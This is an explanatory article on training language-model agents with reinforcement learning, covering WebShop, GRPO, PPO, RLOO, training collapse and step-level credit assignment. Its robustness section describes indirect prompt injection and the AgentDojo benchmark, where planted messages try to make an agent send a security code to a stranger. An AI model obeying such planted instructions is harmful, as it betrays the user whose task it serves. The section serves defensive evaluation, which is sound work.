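# Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning in interactive environments: reward design and adversarial curricula

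## How a language-model agent is trained by trial and error

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, given the text before it. A language-model agent is such a model connected to something it can act on, such as a web browser, a game or a computer's command line. Software gives the model a description of the situation, the model writes text, and the software extracts a command from that text and executes it. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. The environment is the program that presents the task, executes the commands and computes the score.

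AI companies now train agents this way on a very large scale. In a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe environments as central to how the leading labs train their models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments within a year. At Amazon, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, count 3.1 million sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments) for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks. Much of the published research uses far smaller environments. One of them, a simulated shop, is enough to show how the whole process works.

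### One shopping task from start to finish

The shop in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.18 million products scraped from amazon.com, and paid crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions for it. It has four types of page: search, results, item and further details. On the search page the agent can only enter a query, and on the others it can only click a button.

In an example from *ReAct* (2022), an early paper on prompting models to alternate written reasoning with actions, the instruction is to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin for less than 50 dollars. The software places the instruction and the text of the search page in the model's context, the text on which its next words depend. Under the prompt in *ZeroHero* (2026), a study that trains small models on WebShop, the model then writes a brief explanation followed by exactly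 one search or click command. A parser extracts the command, here a search for the main words of the instruction, and the shop returns a new observation, the first page of 50 results with names and prices. The model writes that the first product fits and costs 10.99 dollars, and clicks on it. The item page offers several scents and sizes. The model clicks on "bright citrus", then on the single 3-ounce pack, and finally on "Buy Now", which ends the episode.

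Models also write commands that don't match any button. In the WebShop prompt that *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) reproduces, an invalid action does nothing, so the agent loses a turn. Some trainers add a small penalty for malformed responses.

The score comes only after the purchase. With $r_{\text{type}}$ as a factor that marks down products of the wrong kind, it is

$$r = r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{attributes matched}+\text{options matched}+\text{1 if the price is within the limit}}{\text{attributes required}+\text{options required}+1}.$$

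The attributes are labels, such as "waterproof", that the agent never sees. Suppose the deodorant task requires one attribute and two options. The purchase above then scores (1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1, while an agent that pressed "Buy Now" without choosing a scent or a size would score (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Yao and colleagues give a real example in which the task was to buy white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66. A human shopper took eight actions, including a second, reworded search, and scored 1.0. Their trained agent searched once, opened an item, bought it without selecting any option, and scored 0.2.

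Later work often drops the partial credit. For example, *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

### The same loop in symbols

The *state* is the full situation of the environment at a given step, including what the agent cannot see, such as the hidden attributes. The *observation* is the part the agent receives. A single page rarely contains everything relevant, so the model works from the history, which consists of the instruction and all actions and observations before step $t$. Papers on language-model agents often write this history as $s_t$. The *action* $a_t$ is the model's response at step $t$. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the model with weights $\theta$, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. An *episode* $\tau$, also called a trajectory or rollout,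 is one complete attempt at the task. Its *return* $R(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. If the only reward is an undiscounted score at the end, the return equals that score.

Training seeks weights that make the expected return, $J(\theta)$, as high as possible. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, start from the basic policy gradient:

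$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which to move the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action it took. An action consists of many tokens, so this is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The formula adds up these directions for every action from the first step to the last, $T$, and multiplies the total by the return. $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}$ is an average over episodes that the current policy produces, estimated in practice from a sample. The weights then take a small step, $\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This doesn't require a derivative of the shop,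 so the environment can be any program that yields a score.

Suppose that on the item page the model chooses the scent with probability 0.3, for a return of 1, and buys at once with probability 0.7, for a return of 0.5. The average return is 0.65. With these two actions, the formula raises the model's internal score for choosing the scent in proportion to 0.3 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.105, and lowers the one for buying at once by the same amount. On average, then, an action's internal score rises only if its return is above the policy's average. An update from a single episode is much noisier, because a hasty purchase with a return of 0.5 still becomes more likely. Trainers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, which gives the *advantage*. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common algorithm in this field, uses the average return of several attempts at the same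 task as the baseline.

In practice, many copies of the environment run at once. The pseudocode in *AgentGym-RL*, an open-source training framework, resets each copy to its task, alternates between the environment's observations and the model's responses until the episodes end or reach a turn limit, computes the advantages, and then updates the model. The cycle repeats with the new weights, so the agent practises on situations that its own recent behaviour produces.

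In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), training in the shop with a basic policy-gradient method raised the success rate of a model with 7 billion weights from 37% to over 85%, and cut the average episode from more than seven actions to about four. But shorter episodes don't by themselves show that an agent has improved. When Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning in 2022 to an agent that had first learned by imitating people, its average episode also shrank, from 9.4 pages to 4.8. Its average score rose slightly, but it chose the right options less often, and its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%.

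### What differs from training on single answers

Reinforcement learning was used on language models before it was used to train them as agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier practice as a one-step decision problem: the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score, and the episode ends. An agent takes many turns, and each action changes what it can see and do next. The number of turns allowed has a large effect on success. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a small model on text-adventure tasks that can be solved in four steps. It succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of six steps, 73% with eight and 88% with sixteen. On software tasks, success rose from 3% to 22% when the limit was raised from 10 tool calls to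 40 and the model was given more room for text.

The reward also comes only at the end of an episode. In one example from *ReAct*, an agent in a simulated kitchen must put a clean lettuce on the dining table. It first opens the fridge and finds no lettuce, then sees one on the table, washes it in the sink and puts it back. The episode succeeds, so the basic formula gives opening the fridge the same weight as washing the lettuce. Wen and colleagues argue that this equal weighting encourages redundant steps, and that on long tasks a model may produce too few successes to learn from.

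After a few turns, much of the context may be text that the model did not write, such as shop pages or program output. An update applied to the whole context would train the model to produce this text as well as its own actions. Wang and Ammanabrolu therefore calculate the update from the action tokens only, and attach each reward to the token that ends the model's turn.

Finally, designers can make the environment's tasks harder as the agent improves, or replace the environment with a world model, which is trained to predict what the agent would see next. Attackers can also alter the environment by planting text where the agent will read it.

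### The environments that recur

Most experiments in this field use a handful of environments. Xi and colleagues train on the first five in the table. The sixth row covers software sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the Chinese lab DeepSeek's own system, reports that a single training job may request up to 32,000 of them. The last row is AgentDojo, a security test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues present in a 2024 paper of the same name.

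| Environment | What the agent sees | What it does | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Text description of a household and its objects | Goes to places; opens, takes, cleans, heats, cools and puts down objects | 1 for completing the chore, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop | Simplified text of shop pages | Searches and clicks | Share of the requirements that the purchase meets; in some studies 1 or 0 |
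| BabyAI | Text description of nearby objects in a grid of rooms, with a list of available actions | Turns, moves, picks up, drops, opens doors | Graded score for carrying out the instruction |
| TextCraft | Text of a crafting game modelled on Minecraft | Gets ingredients, crafts items, checks its inventory | 1 for making the target item, otherwise 0 |
| Search tasks (such as SearchQA) | A question and search results | Searches, then answers | 1 for an answer that matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
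| Software sandboxes (such as SWE-Gym) | Files, command output, error messages | Reads and edits files, runs commands | Usually, whether the program passes its tests |
| AgentDojo | Emails, calendars, bank records and web pages, some with planted instructions | Calls tools, for instance to send an email or a payment | A test, not a training reward: one check for the user's task, one for the attacker's goal |

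Small differences between interfaces can matter as much as the subject of the task. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, whereas ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens," for every invalid action.

### Robustness, and why refusal does not count

*Robustness* here means completing the task the user authorised when conditions have changed or when someone is working against the agent. For example, the page layout or the search engine might be different. The main form of attack is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants an instruction in content the agent will read, such as an email or a product description, to divert it from the user's task. The attack is possible because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, has no formal way to tell them apart.

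AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the day's appointments while an attacker plants a message telling the agent to send a security code to a stranger. The first version contains 97 user tasks and 629 such pairings. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted message that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

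They report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack (clean completion). Utility under attack is the share of pairings of a user task with an attack in which the agent completes the task with no harmful side effects (attacked completion). The targeted *attack success rate* is the share of pairings in which the attacker's goal is achieved. An agent that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero, but its attacked completion is also zero, so it is useless to the user.

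An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. One likely reason is that a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even when it tries to follow the injected instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a partial check in AgentDojo, which gives the agent the attacker's task as though it came from the user, to see whether the agent can do it at all. An attack that fails at its own goal can still disrupt the user's task. Under attack, the rate at which most of the 2024 models completed user tasks fell by 10 to 25 percentage points.

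Studies of defences therefore need to measure both attack success and task completion. *StepGuard* (2026), which inserts a guard model before each tool call, measures both on AgentDojo. It also uses AgentHarm, a test in which the right response is to refuse, but there the malicious request comes from the user.

### Two kinds of transfer

One of the two meanings of "transfer" is *transfer of a trained model*, in which the same weights work in a setting where they were not trained. Yao and colleagues tested this by running their WebShop agent, without further training, on the real Amazon and eBay sites. It succeeded on 25% and 21% of 100 instructions, respectively, against 28.7% in the simulator. But Amazon probably has a better search engine, which would have helped the agent. A simple rule (paste the instruction into the search box and buy the first result) went from 9.6% in the simulator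 to 19% on Amazon. The agent's lead over the rule thus fell from 19 points to 6, and a 6-point lead on 100 instructions is weak evidence that the agent is better.

In *transfer of a method*, researchers use one kind of learner, such as a small network that walks around a grid, to develop a reward or a rule for choosing tasks. They then use that reward or rule to train another kind of learner, such as a language model, starting from its own weights. Testing whether the method helps the language model requires comparing it with the same model trained without the method. The grid-walking network's success in unfamiliar mazes doesn't show this. Both kinds of transfer need separate tests for capability and robustness, because an agent can get better at its tasks while remaining just as easy to hijack.

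## Comparing whole episodes with group-relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model with 7 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. Each answer was a single response, and the training raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. For an agent, GRPO compares whole episodes, such as shopping trips, instead of single responses. The update rule stays the same, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

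### From a group of episodes to an update

The trainer first saves a copy of the current model, the *old policy* $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and runs it $G$ times on the same task from the same starting point. The model picks its words partly at random, so the episodes differ. In the shop, one episode might end with the right scent and another with the first product on the list. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Agents' episodes take far more compute, so their groups are usually smaller. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which trains a travel-planning agent, uses groups of eight and allows up to 60 tool calls per episode.

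The environment scores each episode, and GRPO turns the returns into advantages:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's returns. Suppose two episodes out of eight succeed, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some software uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) A success gets a larger advantage on a task that the agent usually fails. If seven of the eight episodes had succeeded, each success would get only +0.38, and the one failure −2.65.

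Every token that the model wrote in episode $i$ gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$, whether it belongs to a useful step or a wasted one. (Variants such as GiGPO also compare individual steps.) With a mask added for the environment's text, the objective from *DeepSeekMath* becomes

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{L_i}\sum_{k=1}^{|\tau_i|}m_{i,k}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,k}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,k}\Big)\right]$$

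$$\rho_{i,k}=\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})},\qquad D_{i,k}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}{\pi_\theta(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}{\pi_\theta(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}-1$$

Here $k$ counts tokens, not steps, and $\tau_{i,k}$ is token $k$ of episode $i$.

The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability that the current weights give to a token, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. It starts at 1. If the trainer makes several updates from one batch of episodes, the weights drift away from the ones that produced the batch, and clipping limits this. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token whose old probability was 0.10, clipping removes the push to raise the probability further once it passes 0.12 if the episode succeeded, or to lower it further once it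 drops below 0.08 if the episode failed. Because the formula takes the smaller of two terms, clipping never blocks the correction of a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

The term $D_{i,k}$ is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is zero if both models give the token the same probability, 0.31 if training has halved that probability, and 0.19 if training has doubled it. *DeepSeekMath* set the weight $\beta$ to 0.04. Many later trainers leave the penalty out, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools for mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps a model in the region where a learned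 reward model is accurate, whereas the accuracy of a fixed rule that checks answers doesn't depend on staying in such a region. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory used by the reference model.

The mask $m_{i,k}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the environment, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of small models learning games, defines its objective over every token of the episode, including the environment's. Masking the environment's tokens improved the performance of a model with 0.5 billion weights on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

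### Groups in which every episode scores the same

If all eight episodes succeed, or all eight fail, every return equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) The model learns nothing about the task from these eight full episodes, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the weights.

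For an agent with success rate $p$, the chance that all $G$ episodes in a group succeed or all fail is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is about 66% at a success rate of 5% and about 0.8% at 50%.

| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
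| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The table is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one that succeeds 5% of the time. Larger groups are wasted less often, but they use more episodes per task, so a fixed number of episodes covers fewer tasks. *RAGEN* tested this trade-off by training on Sokoban with between one and 32 episodes per puzzle. Groups of four gave the highest success rate on two of three test sets, but each set had only 256 puzzles, so most of the differences are small enough to be chance.

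A common remedy is *dynamic sampling*, in which the trainer leaves groups whose episodes all received the same reward out of the update and samples more until the batch is full. It is one of four changes to GRPO in DAPO, a ByteDance training system that *APPO* (2026) describes. The compute used to run the discarded episodes is still wasted, but choosing tasks of suitable difficulty in advance can avoid some of that waste.

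Graded scores make exact ties rarer, but GRPO can then magnify trivial differences. *RAGEN* deducts 0.1 for a malformed response. Suppose all eight episodes in a group fail, and one also contains a malformed response. The seven well-formed failures each get an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed one gets −2.65, the same values as if seven episodes had succeeded and one had failed. The update makes the seven failures more probable.

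### The biases from dividing by spread and by length

This magnifying effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies as one of two biases in GRPO. When returns are 0 or 1, the division shifts weight towards tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Measured by the average size of its advantages, a group with one success in eight would weigh 44% as much as an evenly split group without the division, but weighs 66% as much with it. The single success gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group, while the seven failures get only −0.38 each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes very easy and very hard tasks as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true only of the rare outcome.

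The other bias comes from dividing by length, $L_i$. A failed episode of 2,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 200 tokens does. Among successes, the update favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which uses the plain difference $R_i-\bar R$ as the advantage and divides the sum over tokens by a constant. In its tests on mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion weights, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The paper also examined five open-source implementations of an older algorithm, PPO, and found that all of them divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this division.

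Researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance, so the effect on training is small. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) links the division to unstable training in a model whose responses to the same prompt varied widely in length. A second model, whose responses were more uniform in length, trained stably. Agents' episodes can vary widely in length, which suggests the bias could be worse for them, but these experiments trained models on single responses.

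One comparison on games is a reason to be cautious about the repair. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model on four tasks. GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored within a point of each other on three of them. On FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, GRPO reached 71% and Dr. GRPO only 23%. A possible reason is that 0-or-1 returns have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dropping the division by it at least halves every advantage, while the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output keep their full strength.

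### Two other baselines: PPO and RLOO

GRPO takes its clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network. This *value model*, or critic, reads the history $h_k$ up to a token and predicts the return to come, $V(h_k)$. PPO then computes a separate advantage for each token:

$$\hat A_k=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{k+l},\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(h_{k+1})-V(h_k)$$

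Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the actual later rewards rather than the value model's predictions. If both are 1, as in *RAGEN*, the sum reduces to the actual return from that point minus the prediction. Suppose the value model predicts 0.4 on the shop's results page and 0.9 once the right product is open with the right options selected, and the purchase scores 1. The click on the results page then gets an advantage of +0.6 and the final "Buy Now" gets +0.1, whereas GRPO would give both the same advantage.

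The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to memory use and computation. *DeepSeekMath* also argues for dropping it because it is hard to train to predict accurately at every token when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO needs two sets of weights in memory (the policy and the reference model), while PPO needs three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

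REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, also does without a value model. Its baseline for each episode is the average return of the *other* episodes in the group, in the form that *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes out:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac1{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

In the earlier example, RLOO gives a success an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a failure 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Since the baseline doesn't depend on the episode's own outcome, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. RLOO's advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the one in Dr. GRPO, or 8/7 times for a group of eight, so it also avoids the bias from dividing by the standard deviation.

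### PPO, GRPO and RLOO on the same tasks

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared these algorithms on text adventures. The easier games have two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution, and the harder ones have four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights and tested them on 100 new games. The comparison also included Reinforce++, which has no value model and normalises advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group.

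| Games and model size | Before training | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | Reinforce++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 1.5 billion | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| Harder, 1.5 billion | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Easier, 7 billion | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% | 72% |
| Harder, 7 billion | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% | 33% |

PPO came first in every row of the table, but its lead in the top row may be overstated, because elsewhere the paper reports 80% for PPO, not 88%, under the step limit that gives the 15% starting point. RLOO beat GRPO by 11 to 33 points in three rows, and both failed in the other. In its closing recommendation, the paper nevertheless describes both PPO and GRPO as significantly better than RLOO, which contradicts its own table.

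The absence of a value model can't explain why GRPO trailed RLOO, since neither has one. The cause might be GRPO's division by the standard deviation or the settings used, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. One of those settings is group size, which Wang and Ammanabrolu state only for their software tasks, where it was four. If they used four here too, all the episodes in a group would have had equal rewards in about 52% of groups at a 15% success rate, and in 96% at 1%. They chose GRPO for the software tasks because it took less compute to run, and they didn't run PPO or RLOO there for comparison.

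PPO's lead also shrinks or disappears in other environments. In *RAGEN*, it beat GRPO on Sokoban and a simple gambling task, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake. Moves in FrozenLake go in an unintended direction two-thirds of the time, which makes the return hard to predict and weakens the value model. In *RAGEN-2*, with a larger model, PPO and GRPO averaged 67.6% and 67.5% over four tasks. The text adventures are deterministic, which may make them especially favourable to a value model.

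### Training that works and then collapses

*RAGEN* also reports that training can collapse after early gains. It trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on the gambling task, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and one with 3 billion on WebShop. Each round used eight starting states, with 16 episodes from each. The WebShop agent improved steadily. On the gambling task and Sokoban, success rose at first and then collapsed, later with PPO than with GRPO.

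In *RAGEN*'s gambling task, the model chooses between one option that always gives a reward of 0.15 and another that gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Each option has a suggestive name, such as "Phoenix" or "Dragon". Early in training, the model wrote varied reasoning about the names and the likely rewards, but later it repeated the same phrases almost word for word. *RAGEN* calls this the "Echo Trap". Training reinforces whichever line of reasoning happened to earn a reward, so the model produces more of it and the next batch contains fewer alternatives to compare.

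The spread of returns within a group often fell before training collapsed. On FrozenLake with PPO, it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. As a group's returns become alike, its advantages lose their information, as they do in groups with equal rewards. But the spread also falls when an agent masters its tasks, so a fall doesn't always indicate collapse. A sudden spike in the size of the updates was a more definite sign, and runs rarely recovered after one.

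To prevent collapse, *RAGEN* trains only on the tasks with the largest spread of returns (by default the top 25%), uses a value model and drops the KL penalty. It also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.8, an asymmetry that DAPO introduced for single responses. A choice with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% before clipping stops it, rather than 1.2%. On FrozenLake, filtering tasks helped PPO more than GRPO. With PPO, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it for the whole run.

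The advice to drop the KL penalty doesn't apply to every setting. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's text adventures, PPO's success rate after 30 passes through the training games rose from 43% with a penalty weight of 0.001 to 66% with 0.005 and 78% with 0.01, with all other settings equal. These scores are from early in training, but they conflict with the findings in *RAGEN*, so a trainer would have to test the penalty on the task at hand.

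*RAGEN-2* identifies "template collapse", in which a model writes varied text for each task but the text has little to do with that task. Trainers can miss this because they often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, on the assumption that a collapsing model becomes repetitive. To detect template collapse, the researchers calculate how probable a passage of the model's reasoning would be under each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its own prompt, it should usually be most probable under that prompt. In a complete collapse, this happens only as often as chance allows, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. Across training runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, so the measure is useful as a warning but does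 not reliably predict final success.

The explanation in *RAGEN-2* again involves the spread of returns. If the episodes for a task score nearly the same, the reward gives the model little direction, while the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output remain as strong as ever. Those two terms do not depend on what the task requires, so they reduce the differences between the model's responses to different tasks. To test this, the researchers ranked the Sokoban puzzles in each batch by the variance of their returns and trained four models, each on one quarter of the ranking. Success was 21.1% and 19.5% for the two highest-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. This supports the idea that variance matters, though the difference between the halves is much clearer than any trend within them.

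Their remedy ranks the tasks in each batch by variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO, it raised the rate by 9 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3 on FrozenLake, where the tasks all had similar variances and the filter discarded useful data. The gain also vanished when the researchers made the ice so slippery that chance determined most of the returns, because a large spread then no longer showed that some of the agent's choices were better than others. These figures are the peaks of each run, so they don't show whether a model kept its skill to the end.

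### Variants in use in 2026

Recent technical reports on open-weight models show that GRPO is still used to train agents, with modifications. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, applies a variant to full multi-turn episodes. Its trainer uses dynamic sampling to drop groups whose episodes are all correct or all incorrect, and generates extra episodes to keep the batch size constant. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) releases a set of environments and a 9-billion-parameter model for others to train, and uses GRPO to set the baseline scores. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains an agent to research questions on the web, keeps the original clipping and KL penalty. These reports are too few to establish which variant is most common, and they don't cover the largest labs' closed models.

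Much of the engineering in *K2-Horizon* aims to keep hardware from sitting idle. Some episodes last far longer than others, and most of the hardware would be unused if every update waited for the slowest. *K2-Horizon* therefore trained some models with episodes that lag one update behind the current weights. It trained others fully asynchronously, switching to new weights between model calls while episodes were still in progress and preserving the sandbox's state. A single episode can then contain text from more than one version of the policy, which makes the probability ratio and its clipping matter much more than they did in *DeepSeekMath*. Stale episodes also hurt training in *RAGEN*, where agents learned faster and generalised better when the trainer collected new episodes for every update than when it reused each batch for five or ten updates.

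Grouping episodes makes the waiting worse, because GRPO can't compute any advantage until the last episode in the group has ended. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO in asynchronous training and, as its title indicates, uses single episodes instead. A single-episode algorithm can't compare attempts at the same task, so it needs another baseline.

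## Assigning credit to single steps

GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, so it reinforces mistakes in successful episodes and discourages good steps in failed ones. If a shopping agent opens the wrong deodorant, goes back and then buys the right one, the update also makes the wrong click more likely. If the agent opens the right product but forgets to choose the size, the episode fails and the update makes the correct click less likely.

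Over enough episodes these errors average out, because a harmful action turns up more often in failures than in successes. But agents' episodes take a lot of compute, and averaging is slow with groups of eight. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, placed a 4-billion-weight model in the same intermediate situations before and after GRPO training. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in multi-turn programming tasks and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Its advantage was mainly in recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step about two-thirds of the time and went on to finish 51% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 39% for the original. This fits a rule that reinforces a mistake together with its repair, although the experiment doesn't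 prove that the rule is the cause.

### GiGPO: comparing actions taken on the same page

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), which gives each action a second advantage by comparing it with other actions taken in the same situation. GiGPO draws these comparisons from the episodes already in the group. Because those episodes share a task and a starting point, they often pass through the same pages or rooms later on, especially when the agent goes round in circles. A trainer could also get such comparisons by pausing at every step, trying several actions and playing each one to the end, but this would multiply the number of episodes.

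Once the episodes have ended, the trainer sorts their steps by the state in which the agent acted. A state that serves as the basis for a comparison is an *anchor state*. For step $t$ of episode $i$, the trainer computes the discounted return from that step onwards,

$$R_t^{(i)}=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k^{(i)},$$

where $r_k^{(i)}$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.95. The trainer then collects the returns of all the actions taken in an anchor state $\tilde s$ into a step-level group $G^S(\tilde s)$, and computes

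$$A^S_{i,t}=\frac{R_t^{(i)}-\operatorname{mean}\big(G^S(\tilde s)\big)}{F},\qquad A_{i,t}=A^E_i+\omega A^S_{i,t}.$$

$A^E_i$ is the episode-level advantage from GRPO. The weight of the step-level advantage, $\omega$, is 1 in the experiments. The divisor $F$ is either the standard deviation of the group's returns or 1, and the same choice applies to $A^E_i$. Every token of an action receives that action's combined advantage $A_{i,t}$. Clipping and the KL penalty work as in GRPO.

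Suppose four episodes reach the same page of search results, and success earns 1.

- Episode A opens the right deodorant, selects the scent and the size, and buys it.
- Episode B opens an unscented one, goes back to the results, and then does the same as A.
- Episode C clicks "Next" and never finds the product.
- Episode D opens the unscented one and buys it.

Episode B visits the page twice, so the step-level group has five members. Their mean return is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.41.

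| Click on the results page | Discounted return | Episode-level advantage | Step-level advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right product | 0.95³ = 0.86 | +1 | +0.88 | +1.88 |
| B, first visit: unscented product | 0.95⁵ = 0.77 | +1 | +0.68 | +1.68 |
| B, second visit: right product | 0.95³ = 0.86 | +1 | +0.88 | +1.88 |
| C: "Next" | 0 | −1 | −1.22 | −2.22 |
| D: unscented product | 0 | −1 | −1.22 | −2.22 |

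Feng and colleagues illustrate GiGPO with a very similar case. They point out that GiGPO ranks the right product above the wrong one, which GRPO can't do within a successful episode. The ranking is correct, but B's wrong click still gets a large positive advantage because B recovered from it.

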